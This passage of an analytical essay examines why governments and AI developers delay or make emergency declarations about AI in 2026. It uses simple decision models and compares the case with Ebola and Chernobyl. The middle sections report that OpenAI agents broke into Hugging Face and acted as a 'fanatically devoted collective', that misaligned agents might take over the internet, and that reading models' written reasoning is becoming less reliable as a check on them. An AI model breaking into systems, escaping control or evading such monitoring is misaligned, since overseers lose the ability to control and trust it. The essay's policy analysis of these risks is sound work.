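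The Republicans also lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate in the midterms, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). They lost statewide offices in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina that Democrats had not won in decades, according to the introduction to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026).

Voters had many other reasons to be unhappy, including the economy, the Iran war and immigration. The votes on data centers are clearer evidence of what they think about AI, but ChinaTechNews reports that opponents often complain about electricity costs, water use and noise. Someone who votes against a data center for those reasons may not care about extinction. Officials therefore received a strong signal to restrict construction and a much weaker one to declare an emergency.

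The September accord and the October task force came before the election, so the result can't have caused them, though the Republicans may have seen their defeat coming. The result probably influenced what Trump told CBS about working with Democrats, whose votes he will need from January to pass any law on AI.

A disaster could change the politics much faster than polls do. If AI caused one, opponents would quote the word "hoax" for years. But officials fear that blame only if they expect people to learn what caused the disaster and who ignored the warnings. In the earlier example, if there were only a 50% chance that people would learn this, the official's declaration point would rise from 20% to 40%, even with a disaster certain to strike during the official's term.

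In the autumn, after major outages disrupted banking, air travel and email, Trump said he wasn't worried, and his administration maintained that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. According to Giella, lawmakers called on him to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era panel, to review what had happened. The administration may have been right, but without an independent investigation the public has to take its word, and officials have less reason to worry about what an investigation of the next incident would find.

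### "The Chinese won't pause"

The officials' best argument is that a country that pauses alone may make the world less safe. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the dangerous system still gets built, and it belongs to a rival government. Bessent told Brown that Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, and that anyone could import them without guardrails.

Some invented numbers help to show what the argument depends on. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first to build a very powerful AI system. A hurried American project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a Chinese project has a 15% chance. The total risk is

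0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%

Now suppose that a three-month American pause cuts the risk from the American project to 4%, but raises China's chance of being first from 20% to 35%. The total becomes

0.65 × 4% + 0.35 × 15% ≈ 7.9%

The pause makes a catastrophe less likely, but it raises the chance that China wins without a catastrophe from 17% to about 30%. With these numbers, the United States should pause alone only if a Chinese victory would be less than about a quarter as bad as a catastrophe.

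Bessent has said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". An official who means that literally would reject a pause even if they accepted every safety researcher's estimate of the danger. Someone who accepts the same estimates but fears human extinction more would favor a pause, because people can recover from losing a technology race.

The answer also changes if China might pause too. If there is a 50% chance that it does, and so gains no ground, the United States should pause unless a Chinese victory would be more than about 60% as bad as a catastrophe, even if the pause does nothing to make Chinese AI safer. It would therefore be very useful to find out whether China would pause. Bessent's public certainty that it won't doesn't help, because Chinese officials can quote him as proof that the Americans won't pause either.

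On 10 November Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has promised to slow down. Once the channel exists, American officials might acknowledge an emergency to Beijing before they acknowledge it to the American public.

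Washington can also lengthen its lead over China so that a pause gives up a smaller share of it. If Chinese models are 90 days behind, as the estimates cited by Reuters suggest, a one-month pause uses up a third of the lead. In November the United States moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Such limits could give American companies more time for safety work, if they used it that way, but could also make Beijing less willing to agree to anything.

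Even if Bessent is right about China, his argument only justifies continuing to build AI. A government can declare an emergency, call a meeting of decision-makers and tell hospitals to prepare without stopping any training runs. Bessent seems to think preparation is needed, since he told Brown that the country should worry more about "resilience and defense". But hospitals and power companies are unlikely to spend much on defense against a danger that the president has called a hoax.

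Officials may fear that if they use the word "emergency", the public will demand a pause. That fear is reasonable, since two-thirds of Americans already see at least a moderate risk of destruction from AI. An official who opposes a pause therefore has a reason not to declare an emergency at all, even when a declaration would mainly help people protect themselves.

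## If silence pays, why did AI leaders warn so publicly in 2026?

Developers have commercial, legal and political reasons to keep quiet about a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Yet between June and November 2026, the heads and chief scientists of several leading AI companies repeatedly warned that AI might escape human control, and some asked governments to help slow their industry down. Either they were acting against their own interests, or the warnings harmed those interests less than one might expect.

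### What they asked for

On 4 June Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, promoted a reply by two colleagues with the literally correct title "Anthropic did not call for a pause". Anthropic disclosed some internal data on its productivity and promised to research how developers could check on each other. It wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but did not propose these terms.

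Later that month Amodei asked that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, a request that could cost his company more. Axios reported it in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It asked Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained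 that it should have mentioned the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed in principle but thought the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures.

Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which he wanted to be mandatory. He also admitted that OpenAI's tests showed it could rely less and less on its main method of checking its models, which is to read the reasoning they write out. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", but gave no threshold.

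Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had two reasons for alarm: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

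1. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second needs legal help, because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel restricting output. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union stopped granting such individual exemptions in 2004, so an American waiver might not be enough.

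Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Two days later, President Trump called the fears a hoax. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic gave up more this time. It postponed its next training run and moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Those staff were about 2% of the people LinkedIn listed as its employees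 in July. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The 14-day wait probably costs little. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *D* days loses

*D* × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*) days of research at the new pace

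With an invented *g* of 1.25, Anthropic loses 2.8 days per model, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would make every company lose 12 to 18. If a new model doubled the pace, Anthropic would lose 7 days under its own rule and every company would lose 30 to 45 under the law. The rule sensibly takes the most time from a developer when its models are improving fastest, but the version Anthropic recommends for everybody would take four to six times as many days as its own.

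### From free statements to lost months

The table sorts the year's main acts roughly from cheapest to most expensive for the company or person concerned.

| Act | What it cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's reply to Amodei, September | Nothing | Amodei's essay |
| July petition | Little for companies, some career risk for signers | Fear of automated AI research |
| Anthropic's June report | Some internal data and a conditional promise | Growing use of AI in its research |
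| Pachocki's post, September | A damaging admission about monitoring | OpenAI's internal results |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Privacy and some control over bad news | Amodei's own plan |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Probably a few days per model | Amodei's own plan |
| Anthropic's threshold declaration, November | New duties, mainly security and reporting | Its safety policy, shortly after METR's findings |
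| OpenAI's pause in training, summer | Training time, amount unknown | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April | General sales of Anthropic's best model | The model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic's postponed training run, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The order of the last three is a guess, because neither company has published what its restraint cost. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, but a later Axios article described a pause in only parts of frontier development. By contrast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its run "proactively" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

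A restricted release is weak evidence that a company is alarmed if the government asked for the restriction. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though refusing would have damaged an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works at OpenAI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

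For an individual, resigning was the greatest sacrifice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September rather than contribute to what Coxon saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable startups, and presumably some shares, ten weeks before it went public. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger but stayed. He thought the company was trying its best but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

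The record broadly fits the view that warnings are common but costly declarations are rare. Only one act in the table, Anthropic's announcement about its threshold, was a declaration that triggered duties under an existing policy. Three of the other acts were expensive, but companies took them without declaring anything. A developer may find it easier to slow down than to formally declare its technology an emergency, because it can decide how long to delay but can't control how a government responds to a declaration.

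Counting acts also overstates the share of warnings, because warnings are public and a company can slow down quietly. People who are sincere but unsure would also speak out before making sacrifices, so the count is weak evidence of motive. The change over time is better evidence. Anthropic went from a conditional promise in June to a real delay in November, as one would expect of a company that was growing more worried. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It paused training in the summer, then released GPT-6 Astra three days before its chief scientist warned that nobody could safely keep going at full speed for much longer.

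### Why they spoke

Many of these people are clearly frightened. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the petition's signatory list made on the first day, shows that 267 of 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous and so could not win public credit by signing. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June report.

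Fear does not explain why most of the requests went to governments. A request for rules that bind everyone costs much less than slowing down alone, and the earlier invented example can show how much this matters. There, declaring alone costs a developer 5 and brings it 10 if the danger is real, so it declares at 50%. Now suppose that a rule for the whole industry would cost the developer only 1, because its rivals would slow down too. Calling for the rule costs 0.05 in annoyed officials and has a 1 in 20 chance of success. The call is worthwhile if

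(10*p* − 1) ÷ 20 > 0.05, so *p* > 20%

A developer that puts the danger between 20% and 50% will therefore warn the public and ask for regulation, but not declare an emergency. It need not be lying or even exaggerating. This seems the best single explanation of the 2026 warnings, and the speakers came close to giving it themselves. The petition blamed "intense competitive pressure", and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

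Critics of the petition noted that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The lead sponsors of three state AI laws made a similar point on 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that called on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately. Antitrust law is an obstacle to such a framework, but not to embedding evaluators or waiting longer before reusing a model.

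Pacing could also help whoever is ahead by making it harder to catch up. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Both controls would hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic's American rival OpenAI also endorsed pacing, which suggests that it didn't benefit only the leader, though OpenAI may have counted itself a leader too. Mowshowitz noticed that staff from xAI, which was further behind, were conspicuously missing from the petition.

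Marketing explains some of the timing of the warnings but little of their content. Fortune (2026) observed in January that the remedies Amodei recommends suit Anthropic's existing brand. OpenAI published Pachocki's warning alongside a report on how far it had automated its research, including a record number of experiments per researcher, according to Fortune. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's caution. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets always punish restraint. However, a company that only wanted to look powerful would not have said publicly that it was losing its ability to monitor its models.

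Staff pressure mattered more at some companies than at others. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the petition, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Senior researchers, who are hard to replace, signed more often than most. But the signers were hardly defying their leaders, since Amodei also signed and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's first essay, which may have hastened its publication. However, METR's staff had been inside Anthropic for a month by then, so the company was already trying out something close to its main commitment.

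A warning may protect a company from later blame, since its executives can say they asked for rules and politicians refused. But plaintiffs could also use the warning in court, so executives who cared mostly about lawsuits would have said less than Amodei and Pachocki did. The two men said roughly what executives would say if they cared about their place in history.

### Karpf, Bores and the companies' answers

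Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which the company can revise when they get in its way. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to fail, because they lack the legal mandate that gives bank supervisors their power. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

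Amodei argues that a leading company can push the others to improve their safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". But his argument can justify almost any commercial success, including a record share sale, as a means to more influence. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

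Events since September partly support each of them. Anthropic postponed its next model, which Karpf's account gave no reason to expect, but it did not postpone its listing. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic turned it down, and METR still criticized the company's August report. Karpf is still right that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported by Axios, is OpenAI, which tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. But OpenAI's chief scientist wants mandatory standards enforced by outside auditors.

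OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that no government yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Ball admitted that OpenAI did not have such a policy yet and called that "the big issue". This does not answer the charge about lobbying. Altman's remarks to reporters in July suggest a better defense. He said that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense" but that for mandatory testing the "right version matters a lot" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). A company can reasonably prefer one federal law to many state laws. But OpenAI's lobbyists surely know that until Congress passes one, opposing the state laws leaves the company with no audits.

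### Declaring too early, or for advantage

The motives that delay a declaration can also cause a premature one. A competitor that is ahead might declare an emergency to freeze the race, and one that is behind might do so to stop the leader. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the most powerful AI, and he announced his own AI company less than four months later. A government could also use an emergency to take control of a company it dislikes.

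In the earlier example, a false alarm that harms others by 20 puts the right declaration point for society at about 21%. Suppose that declaring still costs the developer 5 but also brings it a private gain, *G*, because the emergency rules hurt its rivals more. It then declares at

*p* > (5 − *G*) ÷ 10

With a gain of 4, the developer declares at 10%, which is much too early, and with a gain above 5 it declares regardless of the evidence. Any gain above about 2.9 makes a developer that would have declared too late declare too early. An outsider who knows only that a developer is self-interested therefore can't tell which of these mistakes it will make.

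Amodei's motives are hard to judge from his history. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and he supports one now that Anthropic is at the front. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Pachocki, who works for a competitor, independently supports part of this, writing that progress on alignment has mostly come together with general progress in AI. But a cynic would have predicted the same change of mind. If Anthropic falls behind again and Amodei still wants pacing, that will be much better evidence of his motives than either essay.

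Other evidence could come sooner. A company declaring an emergency in good faith should accept a remedy that binds it at least as tightly as its rivals, and accept it first. Anthropic's 14 days, against a proposed 60 to 90, are a start but fall well short. The company should also state in advance which test results would end the emergency, because someone who profits from the restrictions will want to keep the end date vague. Evaluators with no stake in the company should be able to reproduce the alarming result and confirm that it appeared when the company says it did, not months earlier when a rival was ahead. Lobbying records would show whether the company supports the same rules in private. The most useful evidence might be what the company did with its own unreleased model in the week before it spoke, because a company that truly feared the model would already have restricted its staff's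 use of it.

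## Which motives for delay in past emergencies carry over to AI, and which are new?

Too few AI emergencies have been declared to show how often self-interest delays a declaration. Older emergencies offer better evidence because archives and inquiries preserve what officials wrote to one another during the delays. The World Health Organization's response to Ebola in 2014 and the Soviet response to Chernobyl in 1986 left especially full records.

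### Ebola: 138 days

The World Health Organization (WHO) announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after taking advice from an expert committee. Margaret Chan, then director-general, did so on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement, when nearly 1,000 people had died. By the following May, more than 11,000 had died, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

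Internal messages obtained by the Associated Press show that some WHO staff had seen the danger much earlier. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* describes a 25 March memo informing the agency's Africa director that health workers were dying and that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported infections. In mid-April, an Ebola expert in the Africa office wrote to Geneva, "What we see is the tip of an iceberg", and asked for experienced help. That month, a WHO spokesman said publicly that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

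On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, head of the epidemics department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help to control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June Briand and other officials warned Chan that Ebola might soon reach Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They added that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". The risk of spread to three more countries was a strong argument for declaring an emergency, but Chan did not do so for another 59 days.

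Money was also a motive. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths. A WHO Ebola expert wrote that it did so to reassure foreigners working in the mines, which earn much of the country's foreign currency. A government spokesman said Guinea had never tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

Briand later defended the delay, saying that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant you're signing". Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, said that when the declaration came, people responded by restricting travel instead of sending help. Both were partly right. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO, found that more than 40 countries imposed restrictions beyond WHO's recommendations, which kept staff and supplies from reaching the sick. But after the declaration, the United States promised up to 3,000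 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, and Cuba sent over 400 health workers.

A WHO spokeswoman said that "political considerations did not play a role", according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. The panel disagreed. Its reasons for the delay included worries about trade, reluctance to challenge governments, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 swine flu in 2009. It also gave some innocent reasons, such as the small size of earlier Ebola outbreaks and conflicting case definitions that made the figures unreliable. Officials also had no intermediate alert to use. The panel still called the delays "significant and unjustifiable". Fear of another false alarm can't be the whole explanation, because WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014.

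WHO officials waited largely for the sake of the affected countries, whose governments' cooperation they needed, even though WHO had no mines or hotels of its own to protect. An independent judge can adopt the motives of those it depends on, and AI evaluators face the same risk if they need a company's permission to access its models.

### Chernobyl: who knew what, and when

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at about 1:24 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet television announced the accident in a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. on Monday, nearly 68 hours later. Technicians at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radiation that morning, and Time reported that Moscow spent six hours denying that anything was wrong.

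Some of the early silence at Chernobyl came from ignorance. Higginbotham recounts in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, sent his superiors a report on Saturday that greatly understated the radiation. The plant's working meters could not register more than 0.001 roentgens an hour, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, passed on that limit as if it were the highest level. *Political Fallout* (2014), a study that draws on Ukrainian archives, puts the real level about 10,000 times higher. In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), the deputy energy minister, Makukhin, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that staff were cooling the reactor core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate.

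Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in *Turning point at Chernobyl* (The Japan Times, 2006) that the Politburo, the ruling committee, did not have complete information at first and intended to publish it once it did. That may explain the delay in the first hours. But the journalist Vladimir Gubarev told the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, "was clear within an hour", according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (National Security Archive, 2019). By 8 p.m. on Saturday, the Ukrainian government had secretly ordered preparations to evacuate Pripyat with 1,125 buses. The evacuation did not begin until the following afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion.

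From Saturday evening on, ignorance can't explain why nobody warned the residents to stay indoors. Civil defense officials had urged quick action to inform people and move them to safety. *Political Fallout* concludes that the party and the KGB worried more about their own legitimacy than about public health.

The concealment continued after the announcement. *Protocol #1* (National Security Archive, 1986) records that on 29 April a Politburo group approved separate texts for the press, capitalist governments and socialist governments. Radiation in Kiev rose sharply on 30 April, but the May Day parade went ahead. On 8 May the party sent its propagandists a circular, to be destroyed after reading, which stated that the population was being "promptly and fully informed". Later that month a deputy health minister told Ukrainian doctors to leave radiation out of the diagnosis unless a patient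 had acute radiation sickness.

People panicked despite the secrecy. By 30 April police informants were reporting rumors of 600 deaths, and Zubok's *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster* says that hundreds of thousands of people fled Kiev. Secrecy also kept information from officials. At a Politburo meeting on 3 July, Gorbachev asked why he had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. The head of the weather service said he had informed the Ukrainian government on the Saturday, and the party leader of neighboring Belarus said his republic had not received the report.

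The same meeting revealed a much longer delay. National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) quotes the scientist Valery Legasov as saying that specialists had known about the reactor's weak spot for 15 years. Bryukhanov said nobody had told him about a similar event at the Leningrad plant in 1975. There had been 104 emergency shutdowns at his own plant in five years, and he earned a double salary for meeting its electricity quota. Boris Shcherbina, who led the investigation, mainly blamed the operators but also blamed the reactor's design. He thought everyone had been swayed by the industry's advertised safety. The next day the KGB circulated a list that classified information on "the true reasons for the accident".

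For AI, the 15 years before the Chernobyl accident are probably more instructive than the 68 hours after it. During those years, the Soviet nuclear industry was in roughly the same position as an AI developer with a worrying test result. Specialists knew of a danger that the public did not know about, and fixing it would have reduced output.

### Why countries report outbreaks late

Guinea's fears had a precedent. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbors banned its food. It lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease itself cost the country, according to Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. In their model, a country that finds an outbreak reports it only if

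loss of trade ≤ fall in the chance of an epidemic × harm an epidemic would do at home

Reporting an outbreak brings medical help, which lowers the chance of an epidemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that help cuts this chance from 30% to 10% and that an epidemic would cost the country 100. Reporting then saves the country an average of 20, so it will report if the resulting trade ban costs 15 and stay silent if the ban costs 25. It doesn't count deaths abroad. A country that expects to stay silent also has less reason to look for outbreaks.

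Suspicion can make a country more willing to report an outbreak. If neighbors who fear a hidden outbreak have already imposed restrictions that cost the country 10, a full ban costing 25 adds only 15, so the country reports.

Better tests can also discourage a country from reporting an outbreak. If neighbors trust the tests, they relax when they hear nothing and react more strongly to a report. Suppose restrictions based on suspicion fall to 2 and the ban after a report rises to 30. Reporting now adds 28, so the country stays silent. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) adds that informal surveillance, such as rumors, is less likely to discourage disclosure.

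The theory has some empirical support. After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to get vaccinated, which gave African governments a reason to hide the disease. In 1996 an international program began to offer subsidized vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied 54 African countries across both changes. Under the Saudi rule, about 5% more of the countries stopped reporting cases each year. After the vaccine program began, about 6% more reported them each year.

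Reporting fell most in countries with little history of the disease, which could most plausibly deny having it. When the researchers used measles reports for comparison, the fall was smaller and had weaker statistical support, but the later rise remained. They caution that such data can't prove cause. *Concealing Disease*, which examines how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, also finds that states delay because they are unwilling to report, not just because they are unable to.

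Malani and Laxminarayan mention companies that find defects in their products as a similar case. A frontier developer may be worse placed than Peru was. A country that reports an outbreak can expect doctors or vaccines, but nobody has a comparable team ready to make a dangerous AI model safe. If outside help doesn't reduce the danger, then in Malani and Laxminarayan's model the developer has no benefit to weigh against lost business, and any loss is enough to keep it quiet. Their model also suggests that more reliable AI tests might discourage declarations, since customers would take a bad result more seriously.

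### How the old motives apply to AI

Other emergencies show the same motives:

- In February 2020 employers in Bergamo, in the Italian region of Lombardy, assured foreign partners that business was running as usual, shortly before COVID-19 overwhelmed local hospitals.
- British ministers spent years assuring the public that beef was safe before acknowledging in 1996 that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people.
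- In 1918 wartime censors discouraged news of the influenza pandemic, which became known as Spanish flu partly because the press in neutral Spain covered it freely.

All these cases are famous because delay did harm. Delay that turns out to be prudent rarely leads to an inquiry, so the cases show which motives lead people to delay but not how often delay is a mistake.

| Motive | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
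|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Yes, and may be stronger | Customers and investors can leave a developer as importers left Peru, and the developer can expect less help in return. |
| Fear of panic | Changes form | People can't flee a model as they fled Kiev. Officials are more likely to fear falling share prices, hoarding, or demands for a pause. |
| Blame | Weakens before harm occurs, then returns | Bryukhanov had a wrecked reactor to explain. A developer with a surprisingly capable model has a technical success to explain, until someone gets hurt. The fear of a false alarm carries over unchanged. |
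| Secrecy | Changes form | The Soviet state kept its own secrets. AI companies have commercial secrets as well as a government's, and can cite either as a reason for silence. |
| Doubt about the evidence | Yes, and is stronger | Two working radiation meters should agree. Different analyses of Anthropic's data put its acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. |
| Loyalty to past assurances | Weakens for some developers, carries over for governments | Several AI companies have long warned that their technology could be dangerous. Officials who promised growth or dismissed the danger have more to take back. |

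Sincere doubt about a danger can still do harm. At Chernobyl, radiation meters reached the top of their scale, much as an AI model can get every question on a test right. A perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at or above the highest level the test can measure, but a hurried official may report it as the model's actual level. One remedy is a harder test, but a company that expects an unwelcome result can be slow to build one.

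### A hazard that people want to buy

The clearest difference from Ebola is that customers want what makes an AI model dangerous, whereas nobody in Guinea profited from a more infectious virus. Chernobyl is a closer comparison, because its managers earned more by generating more electricity and its designers put economy first. But a reactor that explodes stops generating electricity, and Shcherbina's commission could propose extra control rods and richer fuel, which made the reactors safer while reducing their output somewhat. If a model is dangerous because it finds software flaws better than people do, its developer can't remove that ability without also removing what security firms would pay for. The developer can still reduce the danger without removing the ability by limiting who uses the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

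The motive to keep a dangerous product because it is valuable predates AI. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks earned large profits from the same mortgage securities that later ruined some of them. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, said in 2007 that as long as the music was playing, the bank had to keep dancing. In wartime weapons research, the product is valued because it is dangerous. AI differs from a bomb mainly in who buys it. A developer that withholds a model disappoints hospitals, schools and software companies that had good uses for it, while an army that puts a bomb in storage has no customers to lose.

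The risk that a warning will advertise progress to a rival is also new only in comparison with civilian emergencies. Guinea's announcement of Ebola revealed nothing its neighbors would want to copy, and the news from Chernobyl made that type of reactor less attractive. A warning about AI can reveal that a competitor is ahead, as in Ding's model. Weapons research offers a precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American program, although Germany never came close to having a bomb. AI brings this problem into ordinary commerce, because the company that must decide whether to warn is also competing for customers.

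### A danger that outsiders can't detect

Private control of evidence carries over from past emergencies. Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, as banks held the evidence about their own finances before the 2008 crisis. At the end of each of two quarters in 2008, just before reporting its debts, Lehman Brothers used an accounting device called Repo 105 to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet temporarily. US regulators had staff inside the bank from March that year, but a court-appointed examiner later found that Lehman had not told them about the practice, so putting observers on site doesn't always solve the problem.

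The lack of independent signals is more likely to be new. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl traveled 900 miles to Sweden, where anyone with a meter could detect it. Reports reached the country's radiation authority at about 10 a.m. and its task force met half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). During the Ebola outbreak, the aid group Doctors Without Borders treated patients itself, so it could contradict WHO's reassurances. A jump in an unreleased model's abilities produces nothing that crosses a border. Outsiders may notice a large electricity bill or hear from an unhappy employee, but neither reveals much about what the model can do.

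Secret weapons laboratories are the closest precedent. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Before the leak, the laboratory was about as hard to inspect from outside as an unreleased AI model. But the laboratory wasn't selling its work. An AI developer that wants revenue must eventually release something, which outsiders can then test. AI companies therefore can't hide a dangerous ability for as long as the Soviet army could, unless they use the model only internally.

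It is easier to find precedents for the absence of victims. The Soviet nuclear industry learned of its reactor's weakness when hardly anyone outside the industry had reason to complain. Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021) reports that after a radiation release at Chernobyl in 1982, officials acted "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". Bank supervisors before 2008 also faced a danger that had not yet harmed most people. In both cases, action would have been cheapest before the public saw any need for it.

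People can act even when nobody has been harmed, though. In 1974, although nobody had fallen ill, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. But the biologists were mostly university scientists, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. A frontier AI developer deciding whether to halt its work also has to consider its investors and rivals.

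### Meetings that are too slow and emergencies that don't end

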